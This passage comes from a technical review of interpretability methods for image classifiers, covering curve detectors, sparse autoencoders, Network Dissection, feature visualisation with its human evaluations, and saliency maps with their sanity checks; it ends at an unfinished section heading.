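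*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used the weights to explain how the network builds curves from lines and edges. The researchers then wrote the weights of a replacement network by hand, and its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations. A description detailed enough to rebuild a unit is stronger than a label such as "curve detector", because it explains why the unit should respond to new curves. However, the replacement lacked the original's tolerance of colour and texture, so the description was incomplete.

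Deeper in the network, drawings alone could mislead. Unit 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that the unit is better described as a detector for the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units have no such simple description. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. Suppose feature A activates only the first of two units, feature B only the second, and feature C both equally. The first unit then responds to A and C, which may have nothing in common.

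A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It approximates a layer's activations $z$ as

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(z)$ is its strength. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. In the example, the activations (1, 1) could mean C alone or A and B together. If each direction has length 1, C alone costs about 1.41 and the pair costs 2, so the autoencoder chooses C. This is the right choice if A and B rarely occur together, but new images may combine them more often.

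In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to five early layers of the same network, using 5 billion activations from ImageNet images. Earlier researchers had been unable to categorise one unit, which the method split into features for colour contrast, changes in brightness and complex stripe patterns. Gorton also found new curve features, several of which fill gaps that Cammarata and colleagues had noticed in the orientations covered by the curve units. Looking only at single units had therefore missed some of the curves that the layer represents.

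Cammarata and colleagues had partly attributed the gaps to units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton decomposed one of these units into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means the decomposition depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic evaluation.

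The size of the autoencoder matters too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) analyses feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs that activate the broad feature, then

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r,$$

with little overlap between the narrower sets. The sparsity penalty explains the lack of overlap, since inputs in two sets would have to activate two features. A network may thus have no single correct list of features, only finer and coarser ones.

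Researchers also need a way to score the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the outputs of the residual network ResNet-18, and allowed 16 features to be active at a time. It scored each feature by the share of its most strongly activating images that belong to a single class. Giving more weight to units that already had one meaning improved this score. However, a perfect curve detector would score badly, because it would respond to clocks, wheels and cups, which belong to different classes. The measure also uses only the strongest responses, which were the least ambiguous part of 3b:379's behaviour.

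The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes another approach, which inserts extra layers into a convolutional network to split its channels into ones that each have a single meaning. Both approaches compute the new features from the old units. An autoencoder typically does this with another weighted sum and a ReLU, so its features also have effective templates that change with the input. A dictionary learned on ImageNet may not suit activations from other images.

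### Labels that depend on the image set

Studying ten units for months is impractical for a whole network, so researchers have automated the labelling. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, runs a unit over images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, colour or texture. As *CoSy* (2024) explains, it applies a threshold to the unit's responses to get a mask of active pixels, and then looks for the concept whose marked pixels match that mask best. The score is the intersection over union,

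$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the unit's mask and the concept}}{\text{pixels in either}}.$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, but researchers accept a label if it scores above 0.04. The method can use only concepts that someone has marked, and it assigns each unit only one concept. According to the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), later versions allow logical combinations of concepts or descriptions in ordinary language, but the diversity of the images and the quality of the labels still limit them.

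The choice of images can greatly change the labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 units of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Of these units, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. The table gives some examples, with scores in brackets.

| Unit | Label with Pascal | Label with ADE20k |
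|---|---|---|
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 435 | airplane (0.189) | runway (0.071) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |

The labels for unit 9 agree, and those for unit 435 at least name things that occur in the same photographs. The labels for the other units have no obvious connection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because some concepts appear more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images.

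They also considered whether the units might be polysemantic, and found that the concept from the other collection usually scored below 0.04. This doesn't rule out polysemanticity, because a rare concept gets a low score even if the unit detects every instance of it. Suppose a unit marks all horses and all pool tables and nothing else. If horses make up 98% of the marked pixels in one collection, "horse" scores 0.98 there and "pool table" scores 0.02. In a collection with the proportions reversed, the scores are reversed too. Each label accurately describes the unit's responses on its own collection but would mislead someone who used it on the other.

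Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelling units with images that resemble the network's training data. This works for describing what the network learned, but by their own argument the labels then apply only to similar images. Someone who plans to use the network at a new site would need to label the units again with images from there. That requires images with every object outlined, which few sites have. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) doesn't need outlines. It works with any unlabelled images and takes its list of concepts from any collection of text. Its labels can still change with the images, but checking whether they do takes much less work.

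## Feature visualisation

The label someone gives a unit can depend on the images they use, as the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal showed. Feature visualisation instead starts from noise and changes the pixels until the unit responds strongly. Researchers take the resulting picture to show what the unit detects. Because the picture doesn't come from a dataset, one might hope that it describes the unit on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

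### Searching for the strongest response

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximisation. They could have looked for the training images that activate a unit most, but would then have had to decide how many to keep, what these images have in common and which parts of them matter. Instead they searched all possible inputs of a fixed length $\rho$ for

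$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's response before its non-linear function. Without the fixed length, the search could raise the response forever by increasing the contrast.

The network's weights stay the same throughout, and only the pixels change:

1. Set every pixel to a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the pixels.
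3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the training examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response hardly rises any more.

This procedure can get stuck at a local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest response. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same image, even for units in the third layer. They also fed each unit's image to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit it came from. However, their networks were small and not convolutional, and were trained on handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of photographs.

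### A linear unit gives back its weights

For a linear unit, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, we can find the answer without a search. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot x \le \rho \lVert w \rVert$, with equality only at

$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The picture is the filter itself, rescaled to length $\rho$. Feature visualisation therefore extends the practice of reading a filter to deeper layers.

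Feature visualisation also has the problems of reading a filter as a template. For the spike filter (−1, 2, −1) and inputs of norm 3, the best input is (−1.22, 2.45, −1.22). Its inner product with the filter is 7.35, compared with 6 for the spike (0, 3, 0), and it has dips on both sides that the spike lacks. For the noise-cancelling filter (1, −0.8), the picture shows the suppressor almost as prominently as the signal, and a viewer can't tell which is which.

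In a ReLU network, the gradient is the effective template for the current image, so each step of the search adds a little of that template to the image. The template may change when the image moves into another linear region. When the search ends, the gradient must point in the same direction as the image, because otherwise turning the image towards the gradient would still raise the response. The final image is therefore a multiple of its own effective template, unless it lies on a border between regions. The network may apply a quite different template to a photograph.

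The picture also depends on how the search limits the input. If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, with no limit on the input's length, the best input for a linear unit has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. The filters (−0.1, 2, −0.1) and (−5, 0.1, −5) therefore both give the picture (0, 1, 0), although the first responds to almost anything with a bright centre and the second responds only when the sides are almost completely dark. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting pixels to this range on the digits and got worse results.

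### From noise to recognisable pictures

In large image classifiers, a plain search over pixels tends to produce images that look like noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain that the gradient often has large high-frequency components (fine variation from pixel to pixel), while photographs consist mainly of low frequencies. The search exploits the same sensitivity as adversarial examples, which are images changed almost invisibly in a way that causes a network to misclassify them.

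Later researchers therefore steered the search towards smoother or more realistic pictures. One way is to subtract a penalty, or regulariser, from the response:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

For example, $R(x)$ can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to smoothness. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to get clearer pictures. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, and obtained pictures that look almost real.

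Olah and Schubert (2017) reported in *Feature Visualization* that remarkably simple methods were good enough for visualising features. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the main ingredients of that work were control over the image's frequencies, random transformations and a total variation penalty. Google Research's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how the pictures progress from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects through the layers of InceptionV1. Most of the tests described below use this method.

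Zhu and Cangelosi's own version shows how such a search works. They represent the image by its Fourier transform $z$, which gives the strength and phase of each wave in the image, and start with a random $z$. At each of 1,000 steps, the program turns $z$ into an image, shifts, rescales and rotates the image at random, and passes it through the network. It then updates $z$ by

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big),$$

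where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\tau$ the random transformation and $\eta$ the step size. To visualise a class, they maximise its score before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A search for a high probability could succeed merely by lowering the other scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, while scores of 0 and −5 give it 0.99.

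The random transformations suppress patterns that depend on exact alignment. The filter (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 4 on an input with the same values, but −4 if the alternation moves by one pixel. Over many random shifts these effects cancel, so the alternating pattern never builds up in the picture. This makes the regularised picture easier to look at, but it would omit the pattern that most strongly activates a unit with this filter. The same pattern could appear in new data, for instance as interference from a different camera sensor.

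Zhu and Cangelosi also describe two refinements. Multifaceted Feature Visualization (2016) makes separate pictures for the different kinds of image that activate a unit, since a single picture may show only one of them. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each frequency at its value in natural images and changes only the phases.

### How well people can predict a unit's response

If a picture explains a unit, it should help someone predict how the unit will respond to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Next to the photographs they saw examples of strong and weak activation for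 the same unit, which were either synthetic images or ImageNet photographs.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants compared four ways of presenting the references, and participants did better with photographs in all four. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic ones. Neither experience with convolutional networks nor selecting units that looked easy to interpret made a significant difference.

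The synthetic pictures therefore contain useful information, but examples found by searching a dataset contain more. Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable for familiar data, but the references and the test images both came from ImageNet, so the experiments don't show which kind of reference would help more with tissue slides from another hospital. The test images were also extreme cases, which makes the task easier than predicting ordinary responses.

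Supporters of feature visualisation had claimed that it reveals what causes a unit to activate. Photographs of dogs usually contain eyes, noses and fur together, so they can't easily show which of these a unit needs, while an optimised picture should contain only what activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and placed a plain square on each, in one copy where it reduced the unit's response most and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

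The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each person one of five kinds of reference: synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or no reference. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic pictures, 66–67% with the other kinds of image and 60% with no reference. Synthetic pictures had no detectable advantage over ordinary photographs, even in a test of the causal understanding they were supposed to provide.

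In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in tests like the first one. They ran such a test on two networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the residual network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. Some of the accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured may have come from the same shortcut. But it can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because that advantage remained when participants saw only strongly activating references.

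Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with a harder task. Participants first saw a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In another task, participants described features in words. Altogether, 377 people gave about 13,400 usable responses on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers.

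The clicking scores, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, were 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four similarly sized foundation models (general-purpose networks pretrained on large datasets). Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although it had the lowest clicking score. How understandable a feature seems is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can predict it. Because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, the scores don't measure how much the synthetic pictures contributed.

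Even experts in a specialised field may disagree about what the pictures show. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used a transformer-based pathology model to generate pictures for nine classes of colorectal tissue, then asked four pathologists to classify them. The pathologists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 on real scans but only 0.31 on the generated pictures. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, but pictures that experts interpret so differently are a weak basis for describing what the model has learned.

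### Comparing pictures with photographs inside the network

Human tests can't distinguish a picture that is hard to interpret from one that is unrepresentative of what the network does with photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines activations in the network. If a synthetic picture of a cat contains the features by which a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Basic sanity checks had already exposed problems with another kind of explanation, saliency maps.

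They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures for each class, using the units in InceptionV1's last layer. These units are convenient because everyone knows which class each is supposed to detect. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations caused by pairs of images. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average for photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ for a class's pictures and its photographs. They then rescaled the last of these to

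$$S = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the pictures resemble the class's photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if the pictures resemble the class's photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

In about the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was. The score rose in the last third, but some rise is almost inevitable because the search forces the final unit to respond. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but argue that it should match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

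To test whether an ordinary distribution shift could explain the synthetic pictures' low scores, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ on two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes, which makes it a much larger shift. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs in these collections produced activations much more similar to each other than the synthetic pictures' activations were to those of ImageNet photographs. So either distribution shift isn't the cause of the low scores, or synthetic pictures are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

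This control compares the new photographs only with each other. It shows that two new photographs of the same class activate similar units, but ImageNet photographs of that class could activate different ones. Comparing ImageNet-V2 cats with ImageNet cats would test this directly. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a picture that repeats a cat's ears across the frame could score low even if it activates the same channels as a photograph of a cat.

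A good score wouldn't prove that a picture is right either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that detects only the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, although it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. This mistake matters when cows and grass are no longer correlated in new data.

### What a maximum leaves undetermined

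Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost arbitrarily while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They prove several theorems about how little one can infer about the rest of a function from the position of its maximum, a limit that applies even when nobody has interfered with the network.

Suppose we know the inputs at which a unit's response is lowest and highest, as well as the two responses, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. If we always predict a response halfway between them, our error is at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. The first theorem states that no method can guarantee anything better from this information alone. For any prediction method $D$ and any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same general type, with the same two extremes, for which

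$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Here $D(x)$ is the method's prediction for input $x$. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, for piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU networks, and even for functions that only increase.

The proof uses two simple functions. For a single input between 0 and 1, take

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

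The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so their extremes are the same. But $f_1$ stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises, while $f_2$ rises to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ they give 0 and 1, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that we can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a response is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

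Knowing that a unit is linear isn't always enough to recover its function from its minimum and maximum. On the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the functions $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 4 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 3 and the second gives 1. On a disc of radius 1, their maxima would be at different points, (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), each proportional to the function's weights. Erhan and colleagues described this disc case, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their own negative result for linear units depends on how the inputs are limited. In a side remark in their proof, Geirhos and colleagues treat any linear unit on the square with its minimum at (0, 0) as recoverable. The pair above is a counterexample, but their theorem doesn't depend on this case.

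These theorems concern guarantees, so they don't rule out good predictions for particular units. Participants in the human tests did better than chance, presumably because their guesses suited many of the units they saw. Researchers don't yet know whether training tends to produce units that people can predict from their maxima. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence in 84 InceptionV1 units that had human test results. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search were somewhat easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and the human scores. A second measure of how straight the search path was showed no relationship, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

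### Real examples and the natural image distribution

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm it, and always combining it with other methods, such as looking at photographs that strongly activate the unit. The work on curve detectors shows how to test a hypothesis about a unit, using hand-sorted photographs and drawings. Real photographs pass the sanity check automatically because the network processes them like other photographs. However, the theoretical objection still applies, because two units can have the same ten most activating photographs and respond differently to everything else. Using photographs also means that the results again depend on the particular collection.

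A recent proposal combines features of both approaches. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a feature by a whole distribution of images instead of a single picture. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the feature's activation. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to $p$ by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The solution is

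$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ depends on the chosen level. With $\beta = 0$ this is the distribution of natural images, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to images that activate the feature strongly.

Collecting the photographs that most activate a feature discards every photograph below a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues compared this approach with their own method on an artificial two-dimensional distribution, setting the average activation to the same level for both. At one such level, the cut-off distribution was 0.42 from the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and theirs was 0.31. A small change in the level also altered the cut-off distribution about twice as much as theirs. For real images, they use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and steer it towards stronger activation. They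 report good results on DINOv3, a vision transformer. They call an image faithful if it activates the feature, which is a weaker requirement than helping someone predict the feature's response to new images.

For a linear unit, we can work out how this changes the picture. If natural images have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$, then

$$q(x) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma_x^{-1} x + \beta\, w \cdot x\big),$$

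which is a Gaussian with mean $\beta\,\Sigma_x w$. Up to scale, this mean is the filter's pattern, while activation maximisation returns its weights. With the filter (1, −0.8) and the data covariance from the earlier example, the suppressor therefore disappears from the average image.

Keeping feature visualisations close to natural images can therefore correct a misleading impression of what a unit detects, but it can also hide an input the unit depends on, as a pattern can. A new hospital or camera would require new visualisations, made using enough images from there to estimate their distribution.

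## Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each part of one input by how much it mattered to the network's output. A feature visualisation shows what activates a unit in general, so it can't show why a network classified a particular tissue slide as cancerous. Most saliency maps start from the effective template for that slide, but they differ in how they use it and what they leave out.

### Five ways to score an input

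Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for one class. The simplest map is the input gradient,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

In a ReLU network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the effective template. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes with one input value, as long as the input stays in the same linear region. The gradient omits the biases and the input's own values, so a black pixel can have high saliency.

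Gradient times input multiplies the two entry by entry:

$$E_{\text{GI}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The entries of this map add up to the template's inner product with the input, which is the class score minus the bias term $B[x]$. The map also uses the template of only one region. It gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

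Integrated gradients averages the templates along a straight line from a baseline $\bar x$ to the input:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

The baseline $\bar x$ is meant to represent an absence of features, and for photographs it is often a black image. The map's entries add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$, so they account for the effect of the biases on this difference. The map covers regions of input space beyond the one containing $x$, but only those that the line from $\bar x$ to $x$ crosses. It also doesn't show interactions between inputs. For example, with a baseline of zero, the map for $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) assigns 3 to each input, and the map for $1.5x_1 + x_2$ is the same.

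Grad-CAM scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. If that layer has output channels $A^k$ with $Z$ positions each, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The gradient is the effective template of the layers after $A^k$, and Grad-CAM averages this gradient over positions. This averaging loses no information if the network itself averages each channel before a final linear layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position. Grad-CAM does not show how earlier layers computed the channels from the pixels, and its ReLU removes evidence against the class.

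Occlusion replaces a patch $P$ of the input with some filler $r$ and records the fall in the score:

$$E_{\text{occ}}(P) = f(x) - f(x_{P \leftarrow r}).$$

Occlusion covers patches of the input and measures how the output changes, without using the template. Because it runs the network on the altered input, the measured change reflects the biases and any change of linear region. But the result depends on the values used to fill the patch, and covering patches one at a time can miss interactions between them.

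The toy network from the section on effective templates shows how much these choices matter. It gave the input (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2) a score of 4.

| Map | Scores for the eight values |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0, −1, 2, −1, 1, −2, 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, −4, 2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, −2, 1, 0 |
| Occlusion, one value at a time, filler 0 | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |

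Gradient times input and integrated gradients both produce attributions that add up to 4, but they divide the total differently. On the line from zero to the signal, the ReLU for the spike switches on a sixth of the way along and the ReLU for the plateau switches on halfway, so integrated gradients gives less credit to both.

Removing all three plateau values together raises the score from 4 to 5, but occluding one value at a time suggests that the plateau supports the output, since removing its middle value lowers the score from 4 to 2. The score drops because the plateau's first value becomes an isolated spike in the wrong half of the signal. Removing the plateau's last value makes the filter respond at a second position in that half, but max-pooling keeps only the largest response, which is still 1, so the score stays at 4. Grad-CAM gives a blank map because the network has a single channel,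 and the gradient is +1 at the spike and −1 at the plateau, which averages to zero.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. An edge detector, which involves no network, will outline the bird in a photograph, and a viewer could mistake the outline for an explanation of the label "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to detect such maps.

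One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The other trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned no real relationship between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

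The weight test was run on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

| Map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Input gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change almost at once, but the outline of the object remains |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes, even with no trained weights left |

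Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets its negative entries to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. The test on shuffled labels gave similar results. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit for a network that had only memorised random labels.

The outline in a gradient-times-input map comes from the input. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, almost every pixel is zero, so multiplying the image by random numbers still gives a map in the shape of the digit.

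Adebayo and colleagues also show how convolution itself can produce edges in a saliency map. Suppose a network applies one 3 × 3 filter, then ReLU, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, whether the weights are trained or random.

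### The dispute over the randomisation tests

Part of the dispute is over whether to keep the signs of the attribution scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, recount a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the randomization test when signed scores are compared instead of absolute values. The original results already suggested this, but the bird is still visible to someone who looks only at the map's brightness.

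Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make saliency maps for trained and random networks similar. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the saliency method depends on the network's weights.

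They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for networks that had not trained on the task. Guided Backprop's maps therefore depend on the weights in at least some tasks. But the evidence consists of example maps from a few artificial tasks, and it doesn't make Guided Backprop informative about the tasks on which its maps stayed the same.

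Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, includes the covariance between corresponding patches. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

They also show that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were clearly correlated with those from before, because skip connections carried the signal around that layer. A faithful map should therefore stay similar too. Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to dominate the output of the random layers that follow. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as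 every activation in another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

On ResNet-50 and two other convolutional networks, Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of each map and measured how much the network's confidence dropped. By this measure, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards and divides it among each unit's inputs, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided Backprop also clearly beat all three, which is nearly the reverse of the randomisation results. Blurred images are also unlike the training data, so this test isn't decisive either.

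Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the network it explains. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. Researchers still use the test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image transformer.

### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, kept the network's function the same and changed only how it receives the data. They added a constant $m$ to every input and corrected the first layer's biases to compensate:

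$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

A unit with $w = 2$ and $b = 0$ outputs 2 for the input $x = 1$. If the input shifts by −1 to 0 and the bias rises to 2 to compensate, the output and gradient both stay at 2, but gradient times input falls from 2 to 0.

The experiment used two versions of MNIST, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The paper mentions a convolutional network but describes a three-layer perceptron with 1,024 units per layer, which reached 98.3% accuracy on both versions. The gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet gave identical maps for both versions because they depend only on weights or patterns that the shift leaves unchanged. The table shows the results for methods that divide the output among the inputs, including a further test in which the constant shift was a checkerboard image.

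| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Fails | Fails |
| LRP | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Passes | Fails |
| PatternAttribution | Passes | Passes |

PatternAttribution passes because it uses the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when we add a constant. Kindermans and colleagues also worked out a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in a digit's saliency map for every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

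Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the baseline is part of the question. The map explains why the score differs from the baseline's score. On the original data a baseline of zero is a black image, but after the uniform shift it is a white one, so it is no surprise that the answer changes. If we shift the baseline along with the data, then

$$(x + m) - (\bar x + m) = x - \bar x,$$

and the map stays the same for any constant, including the checkerboard.

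The reply is correct, but the user must still decide which question to ask. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map cannot show which black pixels a network used to recognise a black cat. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two baselines and found that the choice mattered, although both often gave results close to guessing. They argue that knowing the right baseline in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the network.

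The test models a change in preprocessing where an engineer has adjusted the network to compensate. If a new scanner adds a constant to the input and nobody corrects the biases, the network's output may change, and a faithful saliency map can then change too.

### What an attribution can't guarantee

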